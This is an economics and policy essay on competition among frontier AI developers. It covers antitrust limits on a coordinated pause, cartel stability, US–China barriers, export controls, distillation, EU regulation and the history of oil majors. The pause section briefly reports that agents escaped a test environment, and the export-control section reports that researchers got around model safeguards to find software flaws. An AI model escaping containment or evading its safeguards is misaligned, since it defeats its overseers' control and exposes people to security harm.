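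### Limits on price, output and speed

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, which means courts will not consider a justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers how these rules would apply to AI developers.

| What developers agree to limit | Example | Likely treatment in US law |
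|---|---|---|
| Price | A minimum price per token | Illegal per se |
| Output | A cap on the computing each uses to serve customers | Illegal per se |
| Development speed | No larger training run until the last model passes a safety test | Unsettled |

A limit on speed resembles a limit on output if it keeps new models off the market, and Felstead thinks a court might therefore condemn it per se. But customers could still use existing models as much as they liked, and developers could still undercut one another's prices. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) on output limits, but the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in that case because college sports can't exist unless the competitors agree on some things. Developers could try a similar argument about safety, although the NCAA lost the case.

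The legal risk depends largely on how firmly the developers commit themselves. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is low. OpenAI made such a decision on its own when it paused training for a second time in September, after its agents escaped a test environment. A formal agreement to stop together carries the highest risk. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend legally than a formal agreement, but one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product.

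Safety may not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In a case decided in 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would hurt many people who never bought the product. Still, a company's lawyers would have to weigh the risk of years of litigation, treble damages and suits by state attorneys general.

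The closest precedents for an agreement to limit the pace of AI development come from carmakers. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled, so no court decided whether the agreement was illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices. In both cases the carmakers held back a safer product, whereas AI developers would say they were holding back a dangerous one.

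European law is broader on paper. It covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so coordination that falls short of an agreement can be illegal, though companies may still act alike if each decides independently. The EU treaty also specifically prohibits coordination that limits "technical development". Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it brings benefits that consumers share, but they have to judge for themselves whether it does. Constantin points out that nobody in Europe could grant the waiver Amodei wants. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance is not an exemption.

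### For and against a waiver

The case for a waiver starts with how little one developer can achieve by slowing down alone. If Anthropic did so, another developer would take the lead and the frontier would advance almost as fast. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead explains that none could be confident the others would follow. Developers could therefore all want to slow down, know that their rivals want the same, and still have to race because the law discourages them from making promises they can rely on.

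Legal uncertainty can also prevent cooperation that would turn out to be lawful. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into how competitors may work together. New guidelines could clarify which safety talks are acceptable, though they would probably help less with a slowdown. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies that collaboration in AI often benefits customers. But Mercatus's test for harmful collaboration includes the suppression of innovation, which is close to what a slowdown is meant to do.

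Critics object to letting the leading companies decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and was preparing to sell shares while it called for restraint. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The writer Cory Doctorow objects that a waiver would protect incumbents.

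A joint slowdown could be profitable even for sincere developers, so the critics don't need to assume bad faith. Suppose half of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026 went to research, as in Amodei's example of a profitable developer. Cutting research computing by a fifth would then have saved about $1.0 billion, more than the company's operating loss of $0.6 billion. A developer that cut alone would risk losing customers to better models. If all the leaders cut together, that risk nearly disappears, and they are more likely to keep their current ranking.

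Anthropic answers the charge of sheltering incumbents by saying that the rules it supports burden the largest developers most. An August 2026 post written on the company's behalf, archived by the newsletter The Code, cites SB 53, a California safety law that the post says exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue. This is a good reply, but the exemption makes a slowdown harder to sustain. Exempt developers could catch up while the leaders held back, which would push the market towards dissolution. If the limits applied to everyone, the leaders would keep their lead.

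A waiver could come from the Justice Department or Congress. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue them over a particular plan, but private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* could still sue. Congress could block those lawsuits. A 1984 law already requires courts to judge registered joint research ventures under the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. It would suit joint safety research, but it generally does not cover promises by the members to restrict their own separate research, which pacing involves. A new federal waiver would also have to override state antitrust laws to give full protection.

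Felstead prefers a law that would require developers to stop at defined thresholds. A company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A mandate also answers Karpf's objection about penalties, which a waiver alone does not. Amodei has moved toward this position, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, asks for legislation that includes pacing and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports him on this. Congress does not appear to have passed either a waiver or a pacing law by early December.

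### Would an "AI OPEC" hold together?

Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that AI developers could form anything like OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states that tries to limit its members' production. Hoffman argues that technology executives are too competitive and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to take part. Temperament is weak evidence, since competitive executives have run many cartels. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of cartels in 2006 and found that they lasted about five years on average. Cheating ended some of them, but new competitors and changing conditions were bigger problems.

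A pacing agreement would be harder to monitor than an agreement to fix list prices. Rivals can see one another's releases and, to some extent, their data centres, but not their research. If the agreement limited only releases, a developer could keep a stronger model to itself and use it to build the next one. Limits on training would need inspectors inside each company, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verification. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause work, such as verification, notification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

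Early detection would greatly reduce what a member could gain by cheating. The evaluation organisation METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. Suppose an agreement slowed this to every eight months, and one member secretly kept to the old pace. After eight months, its models could complete tasks twice as long as its rivals' models. If inspectors caught it after one month, the tasks would be only 9% longer. The other members could then resume their old pace, but the cheater would keep what it had learned.

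AI developers may have less reason to cheat than the members of an ordinary cartel. A company in a price cartel would always like to cheat if it could avoid retaliation. A developer that fears losing control of its models might prefer a joint slowdown to racing ahead alone, and would then need only proof that the others had slowed down. In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But the slowdown would last only if every member had this preference and kept it as the commercial value of a lead grew.

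Companies outside the agreement are a more serious problem. Suppose the members are 12 months away from a dangerous level of ability, and an outsider is six months behind them. If the members halve their pace, they will take 24 months to get there and the outsider will take 18, so the agreement will delay the danger by six months instead of 12 and give the outsider the lead. The members can't delay the first arrival by more than the outsider's lag, however much they slow down. They would also have a strong reason to leave the agreement after 12 months, when the outsider drew level.

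This calculation is too pessimistic if the outsider depends on copying the leaders, because the outsider would then slow down when they did. It is too optimistic if the outsider is Meta, which can afford its own research and may be less than six months behind. A law could bind Meta, but not the Chinese developers. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give developers an extra year or two to work on safety. Without China's cooperation, American developers could gain that much time only if their Chinese rivals were at least a year behind or depended heavily on copying them. In his November essay, Amodei therefore combines pacing, talks with China and continued controls on exports to it.

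## How do borders and national rules change the number of developers?

The square-root formula treats the world as a single market. If customers spend $200 billion a year and entry costs $10 billion, the formula gives four developers. If a border splits that market into two closed halves of $100 billion each, each half can support three developers, for a world total of six. This is because the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

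| | One open market | Two closed halves |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the world | 4 | 6 |
| Developers each customer can choose from | 4 | 3 |
| Total spent on entry | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Cournot price | 1.33 × *c* | 1.50 × *c* |
| Each developer's profit after entry costs | $2.5 billion | $1.1 billion |

Customers pay for the two extra developers through prices that are an eighth higher. In general, cutting a market into *k* equal parts multiplies the total number of developers by √*k*, and leaves each part with the original number divided by √*k*, before rounding. Unequal parts add fewer developers. If one side has $150 billion to spend and the other has $50 billion, the first supports three developers and the second supports two. A country whose customers spend less than $10 billion can't support even one.

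All of this assumes that *F* stays at $10 billion on both sides. If developers instead scale their spending to their market, as Sutton's theory predicts, those in each half would spend half as much, and each half would still support four developers. The world would then have eight, all with weaker models. Rivalry between governments makes this less likely, because a bloc that fears falling behind will want its developers to match the other side's spending, regardless of what its own customers can afford.

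### When a model can cross the border

A developer that has trained a model for its home market can start selling it abroad for an extra cost, *G*, that is much less than *F*. *G* covers testing the model against foreign rules, registering it and adapting it to local requirements. With three sellers in each half, a developer earns $11.1 billion before entry costs. A fourth seller would reduce that to $6.25 billion each, so a foreign developer stays out only if *G* is more than $6.25 billion.

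If *G* is lower, the foreign developer enters, and developers that sell only at home no longer earn enough to cover their $10 billion, so they have to sell abroad too or leave. A developer that sells in both halves pays $10 billion plus *G*. Four such developers would earn $12.5 billion each, so all four survive only if *G* is below $2.5 billion, and otherwise three do.

| Cost of entering the other half | Sellers in each half | Developers in the world |
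|---|---|---|
| More than $6.25 billion | 3 | 6 |
| $2.5 billion to $6.25 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Less than $2.5 billion | 4 | 4 |

A moderate barrier leaves fewer developers than no barrier, because it raises every developer's costs without keeping any of them out. The three surviving developers could all come from the same half.

The timing of a barrier also matters. If three developers already sell in both halves, each earns $11.1 billion abroad and will stay as long as compliance costs less than that. A new local developer would be the fourth seller and couldn't cover its entry cost. A government that wants its own developers has to keep foreign ones out before they establish themselves, or raise the barrier much higher later.

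### How China and the United States keep their markets apart

China kept foreign developers out early. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public, and its answers must reflect "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite reports that the regulator expects developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

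An American developer could afford such tests, which cost little compared with training a model. It would find it much harder to justify training a model to meet the Party's requirements to customers and politicians at home. OpenAI doesn't offer its products in China, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ links their absence to the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

American developers have added barriers of their own. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies under Chinese control anywhere in the world. The ban applies to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms in the restricted regions. Anthropic's stated reason, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), is that governments such as China's can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

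OpenAI and Google are less strict. In July 2026 both confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they supplied models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three companies that the Pentagon accuses of ties to China's military. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) reports that the sales were legal because US export controls covered particular companies and places rather than the technology itself. OpenAI serves Chinese-owned customers in countries where it believes it can detect abuse. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cut off users linked to Alibaba a month earlier, on suspicion that they were using its models' answers to train a competing model. Google conceded that location-based limits are easy to get around, and Anthropic conceded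 that its own ban is hard to enforce.

The US government has concentrated on chips. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. It requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing to companies based in China. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions.

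Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant computing at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a model. A Chinese developer could still rent amounts below the threshold in several places. But the rule adds together data centres that operate as one network, so the developer couldn't easily combine them for one large training run.

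In the worked example, chip controls raise the entry cost, *F*, on one side of the border. If *F* doubled to $20 billion in the Chinese half, that half would have room for two developers instead of three. The controls may also leave the remaining developers with weaker models, which matters more for a balance at the frontier than how many remain.

### The export controls on Anthropic

For 18 days in the summer of 2026, the US government applied export controls to two AI models as well as to chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed a US company's warning that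 researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune*. Two weeks later the department allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models.

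The controls no longer apply, but the department has reserved the right to bring them back. Their legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown's lawyers point to three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export, and to a bill in Congress that would give the department the power it assumed it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds. The November chip rule also repealed a control that the government had never enforced, on exporting the trained parameters of some models.

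A short shutdown can still affect which developers foreign customers choose. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that the shutdown would draw attention to China's open models, which nobody can switch off once a customer has downloaded them. Some European lawmakers, including members of the European Parliament, called Washington's power a "kill switch". A foreign company that depends on Claude now has reason to keep a second supplier. Another American supplier may not be enough, because OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that same month at the US government's request.

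### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls make it more expensive for Chinese developers to stay near the frontier, but they can cut the expense through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US security agencies accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and that Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5. The agencies say the companies spread their requests over many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection.

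China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had made a similar case in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. It denied then that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also said the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

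The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the US agencies concede this. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. The agencies object to its scale and to the evasion of those terms. Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

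Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model to build 10,750 bilingual training examples for one of Alibaba's models. The documents show that distillation has spread from universities into industry, and that Beijing encourages it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. They don't show how much of Chinese developers' progress it explains. A US official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies disagreed, and thought that better engineering, algorithms and data also mattered.

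The dates cast some doubt on the strongest form of the American claim. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total because of the June shutdown. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but it could hardly have used them to build the model from the beginning. It could have used answers from older American models over a longer period.

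If distillation matters as much as the US official believes, the Chinese developers are less independent than their number implies. They could keep within a few months of the American leaders but would struggle to overtake them, and they would fall further behind if the leaders found a way to stop the copying. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

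### How much gets through

Users get around the barriers in both directions. Some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and some Chinese companies use foreign subsidiaries. Chinese models enter the United States far more easily, because most of them are open-weight and *G* is therefore close to zero.

In Menlo's survey, Chinese models took 89% of what US businesses spent on open models, but only about 3.6% of what they spent on all models. If Chinese models also had 89% of open-model use, they would handle about 17% of US businesses' tokens. Their share of tokens would be larger than their share of spending because open models cost less, averaging $0.13 per million tokens in the survey, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Not all of the money spent on Chinese models reaches China, because an American company that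 hosts Kimi may keep much of what its customers pay.

Some of the use is also indirect. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. Customers of these products may not know they are using a Chinese model.

A one-way barrier could in theory help protected developers drive out foreign rivals. Suppose the three developers in the closed half of the worked example can sell in the open half at no extra cost, while the open half's three cannot sell in the closed half. Six sellers then share the open half and earn $2.8 billion each there. The open half's own developers earn nothing elsewhere, so they leave. The protected developers each earn another $11.1 billion at home and stay profitable. In 1984 the economist Paul Krugman described this effect as import protection that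 promotes exports.

Chinese developers receive only 3.6% of spending, so they are far from driving out their American rivals in this way. The example assumes that the models are equally good, but American businesses evidently consider the leading closed models worth much more. Chinese developers also give up much of their foreign profit by publishing their models. Still, the example suggests that American developers have more to fear from a Chinese rival that catches up than it has to fear from them, because they have no access to its home market.

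### Europe's open market

The European Union regulates American models without shutting them out. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the website Inhumain, these duties include testing the model against deliberate attacks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft and intrusion. In early 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta exceeded the threshold.

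Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 is about $1.0 billion. A fine of that size would be serious for a company with thin operating margins, but it probably wouldn't make Anthropic leave the European market.

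Europeans have often had to wait for American AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its launch in the United States and Britain. Anthropic released its Claude chatbot in the EU in May 2024, about ten months after its launch in those two countries. Meta delayed its assistant until March 2025 and did not license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to companies based in the EU. European privacy law, which predates the AI Act, caused the delays at Google and Meta. Most of these products eventually arrived, so the rules protected European developers from competition for a few months at best.

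Compliance costs in Europe probably protect large companies more than European ones. A cost of $50 million would be 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue for those nine months, but 10% of yearly revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found a similar effect when the EU's general privacy law took effect in 2018. Websites quickly dropped 15% of their outside technology suppliers, mostly small ones, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%. The AI Act reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest models, but a European developer would face those duties as soon as it trained a model large enough to compete at the frontier. China's rules protect Chinese firms more effectively, since no leading American developer competes under them.

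Europe is trying to make up for this with public money. In early 2025 its leaders announced €200 billion for AI, with €150 billion pledged by a private initiative and €50 billion coming through the Commission's InvestAI programme. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* adds that the Commission set aside €20 billion for the first four or five "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI. By comparison, the five largest American technology companies were expected to make $660 billion in capital investments in 2026 alone, according to the OECD.

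The worked example gives a rough cost for a European frontier developer. Suppose Europeans account for $40 billion of the $200 billion market, and four foreign developers already serve them. A fifth developer that sold only in Europe would earn $1.6 billion a year and need a subsidy of $8.4 billion. If it sold everywhere, it would earn $8 billion and need only $2 billion, but each of its four rivals would also lose $2 billion a year until one of them left. A state-backed developer in an open market can therefore replace a foreign one without raising the total number of developers. European governments paid similar subsidies for Airbus. The AI programme mainly pays for computing, and that doesn't ensure that any developer will use it to reach the frontier.

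Whether Europe needs such a developer depends on how the market evolves. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026), a senior fellow at Mozilla, describes four possible futures, based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | What it means for Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Having no frontier developer stops being a handicap |
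| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Makers of applications have an opening |
| Big AI | No | High | Europe can do little more than manage its dependence |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Industrial data gives Europe its strongest position |

Generic AI is close to a dissolution of the oligopoly, and Big AI is close to the present balance. Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the valuations of today's frontier developers. Europe would also be hurt most under Big AI if a foreign government cut off access, because there would be no equally good model to switch to. In the two scenarios with interchangeable models, Europeans could change supplier, though under Brent Crude AI all the suppliers might be in the United States and China.

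A subsidy for a general-purpose European model is therefore a bet on the Big AI scenario, where it would be most useful but also most expensive. Gahntz instead recommends measures that would help in almost every scenario, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers and using public purchasing to support alternatives. Europe would still depend on foreign suppliers for hardware, and Gahntz expects chipmakers and computing providers to profit in all four scenarios.

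### A survivor in each bloc, or a monopoly?

Borders may guarantee the world at least two developers. No American company can drive DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba out of a market it can't enter, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let its last frontier developer fail. But each bloc could still end up with a single developer that faces no competition at home.

Both can be right at once. Suppose the cost of staying at the frontier triples to $30 billion while customers still spend $200 billion. An open world then has room for two developers, and two closed halves have room for one each. The border no longer adds any developers, but it leaves every customer with one supplier instead of two. A closed market can support a second developer only if its customers spend at least four times *F*, so the risk of regional monopolies grows whenever costs rise faster than sales.

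That point seems some way off. The six companies that the US agencies named are all Chinese, and at least three American developers compete at the frontier. But the optimist's guarantee is weaker than it sounds. After Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 19 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. A protected developer can survive for years that far behind without restraining the leader, so the balance could collapse even if both blocs kept a developer.

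Neither bloc is self-sufficient. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the concentration index for each stage of the supply chain. The index was about 1,150 for the use of frontier models. It was 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, which all come from the Dutch firm ASML, and about 9,800 for the production of gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China. ASML can't sell its most advanced machines to China. Each side can therefore make it harder for the other's developers to keep going. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing such an input altogether, because even a large price rise would barely change the cost of the final product.

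Being able to download models from other countries gives customers some protection against regional monopolies. If only one American developer were left, its customers could still download a Chinese model, and the price the developer could charge would depend on how good that model was. Customers would lose this protection if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, or if the US government barred American companies from using them.

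## What do the oil majors and aircraft makers show?

Two industries show how a balance among a few firms can last for decades. Seven companies led the international oil business from the 1920s to the early 1970s, and Boeing and Airbus have built nearly all the world's large airliners since 1997. The oil companies restrained one another through agreements and joint ventures. The cost of designing new aircraft drove out the weaker manufacturers, and European governments funded a new competitor, Airbus.

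### How seven companies came to control the oil trade

Under their later names, the seven were the American companies Exxon, Mobil, Chevron, Texaco and Gulf, plus Royal Dutch Shell and British Petroleum (BP). Oil & Gas Journal's *Seven Sisters redux* traces Exxon, Mobil and Chevron to John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, which a US court broke up in 1911. The companies expanded abroad through concessions, in which a government gave one company the sole right to produce oil over a large area for decades. Chevron's Saudi concession of 1933 ran for 60 years and eventually covered 444,000 square miles, so a handful of such contracts closed most of the Middle East to newcomers.

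The seven oil majors' share of production outside North America and the Communist countries rose from 72% in 1960 to 76% in 1966, according to Sampson's *The Seven Sisters*. According to MERIP, a research group that studies the Middle East, in 1972 they had only a third of production in the United States, where oil was expensive to extract, but 88% in regions where extraction was cheap, such as the Middle East and Latin America. As a result, they probably earned close to three-quarters of the industry's profits.

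### The two agreements of 1928

In July 1928 the owners of what became the Iraq Petroleum Company signed the Red Line Agreement. BP, Shell, a French company and a group of American companies each held 23.75%, and the dealer Calouste Gulbenkian held the other 5%. All of them promised not to seek oil separately in most of the former Ottoman Empire. The US State Department had demanded an "open door" for American business there, but it accepted the agreement once American companies were included. Gulbenkian later wrote, "Never was the open door so hermetically sealed," as quoted in a US Senate subcommittee's report, *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*.

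The agreement bound only the companies that signed it. Gulf, which belonged to the American group, had to give up an option on oil in Bahrain, and Chevron, which had not signed, bought it. Chevron then went on to Saudi Arabia, the richest oil territory in the region, which the agreement had closed to its signatories.

That September the heads of Exxon, Shell and BP met at Achnacarry, a castle in Scotland, and agreed to divide sales as well. Under their "As-Is" agreement, each company would keep its existing share of every market outside the United States. If total sales in a country grew by half, each company could increase its sales there by half. The companies would also share storage and transport facilities instead of building rival ones. Later agreements set quotas for each country.

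The companies also needed a common price. Under a system called Gulf-plus, a buyer anywhere paid the price of oil in Texas plus the cost of shipping it from the Gulf of Mexico, even if the oil came from somewhere closer. Suppose oil cost $1.00 a barrel in Texas, and shipping to an Indian port cost 80 cents from there but 20 cents from the Persian Gulf. The Indian buyer paid $1.80 either way, and a seller in the Persian Gulf kept the extra 60 cents. Every seller could work out the same price from public figures, which removed much of the uncertainty about secret discounts that makes tacit collusion difficult.

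Neither system held up well against outsiders and war. After the East Texas oilfield was discovered in 1930, producers outside any agreement flooded the market and prices collapsed. Prices recovered only after a state regulator, the Railroad Commission of Texas, limited each well's output. During the Second World War, rerouted tankers and discounts on Middle Eastern oil undermined Gulf-plus. By 1945, according to *Squabbling Sisters* (2018), a history of oil pricing, buyers and sellers in the Persian Gulf were negotiating prices case by case, and the same grade of oil sold at several prices.

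### Sharing the oilfields

Joint ownership lasted longer than the price system. By the mid-1950s the seven companies owned the main Middle Eastern producers together.

| Producing company | Owners and their shares |
|---|---|
| Iraq Petroleum | BP, Shell and the French company 23.75% each; Exxon and Mobil 11.875% each; Gulbenkian 5% |
| Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | Chevron, Texaco and Exxon 30% each; Mobil 10% |
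| Kuwait Oil | BP and Gulf 50% each |
| Iranian consortium | BP 40%; American companies 40%; Shell 14%; the French company 6% |

Aramco is the clearest example of how this reduced competition. In 1946 it belonged to Chevron and Texaco, which could produce a barrel for 33 cents and sell it for as little as 90 cents, while the older companies charged $1.30 or more. Exxon and Mobil feared losing their European customers and offered to buy a stake. They also wanted Aramco to stop supplying its owners at cost and instead charge them a higher price, then divide the profit among them.

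An owner that gets oil at its cost of 33 cents a barrel can sell it for 90 cents and make 57 cents. Suppose Aramco instead charges each owner $1.30. Aramco then makes 97 cents a barrel, and an owner with a 30% share gets 29 cents of that back, so its net cost is $1.01. If it sells at 90 cents, it now loses 11 cents. The owners don't have to promise not to undercut each other, because undercutting is no longer profitable. One Mobil executive expected the change to lead to "the stabilization of the world price of oil".

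Chevron could have refused. Ronald Stoner, one of its directors, argued that Aramco had the cheapest oil in the world and should use it to take customers from Exxon. He suggested selling to smaller American companies that needed foreign oil. He also noted that Exxon could never get ahead of Shell while the two shared their oilfields abroad, because any increase in output helped both. But Chevron, the company best placed to start a price war, found it more profitable to join its rivals. Its own study estimated that Exxon's customers would double Aramco's value from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. A third of Aramco would then be worth about $730 million, compared with $550 million for half of it without those customers.

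Exxon and Mobil had to get out of the Red Line Agreement before they could join Aramco. BP consented more readily after they agreed to buy large amounts of its oil for 20 years, under contracts that limited where they could sell it. The French sued and eventually settled for better terms in Iraq, without a share of Aramco.

### The report of 1952

The US Federal Trade Commission began investigating these arrangements in 1949, and its staff finished a report two years later. The staff found that the seven companies controlled most of the oil, refineries, transport and marketing outside the United States through layers of jointly owned subsidiaries. They wrote that such concentration "facilitates the development and observance of international agreements regarding price and production policies". According to the FTC's own history, Secretary of State Dean Acheson warned that publication could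 harm American aims in the Middle East, and President Truman asked the commission to keep the report secret. A Senate committee published it in August 1952 with some passages removed.

The Department of Justice went further in *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel*, telling the National Security Council that a cartel dating from 1928 divided world markets and kept prices uncompetitive. It said that at least three American companies had overcharged a US foreign aid agency by about $70 million in roughly three years, judging by the lower prices they charged one another. The department wanted a criminal case, but Truman ordered a civil one a few days before leaving office. That case ended in 1968 without a trial.

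The courts therefore never fully tested the accusations, and some observers thought them exaggerated. The Spectator's *Oil Accused* found no very sinister plot and little that was new. The economist Wayne Leeman called the industry a natural oligopoly, because few firms could pay for wells, tankers and refineries on an efficient scale. High costs probably explain why there were so few companies, but not why those companies went to such lengths to divide markets and share oilfields. Aramco's owners had been ready to compete hard until they sold part of the company.

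The US government's treatment of the oil companies also bears on the dispute over an antitrust waiver for AI safety. In 1954, while its civil case was under way, the government encouraged the five American defendants to join BP and Shell in the Iranian consortium, because it wanted Iran's oil back on the market and feared Soviet influence in Iran. The attorney general advised that joining would not in itself break antitrust law. A government that considers an industry vital to national security may therefore tolerate cooperation that it would otherwise prosecute. That is encouraging for developers who want to coordinate on safety, but the government might also tolerate coordination on prices.

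### How the seven lost control

Smaller oil companies had entered the Middle East and North Africa by the 1960s, and prices were falling. Yet Sampson's figures show that the seven companies' share of production rose in the first half of that decade, so entry alone did not dissolve the oligopoly. The entrants weakened it more by giving governments other companies to bargain with than by competing for sales.

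Libya had deliberately given concessions to many companies. In 1970 its new government ordered one of them, the American independent Occidental, to cut production while it demanded more money. Exxon could have replaced Libyan oil with oil from elsewhere, but Occidental had almost no other foreign supply, so it asked Exxon for oil at close to cost. Exxon refused. Occidental then accepted a higher price and higher taxes, and the other companies in Libya had to follow. The leaders could have protected themselves by helping a competitor, but did not do so in time.

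The producing states had organised too. Saudi Arabia, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Venezuela founded OPEC in 1960, after the companies cut the official prices on which they paid tax. OPEC's members began to set prices themselves in late 1973 and roughly quadrupled them within months. Governments also took over oilfields. Iraq nationalised the Iraq Petroleum Company's operations in 1972, and others followed. By MERIP's figures, the seven companies' ownership share of world production fell from 61% in 1970 to 22% in 1981. The companies still bought oil from the states that had taken over the fields, which brought the share they controlled to 37% of non-communist production in 1982.

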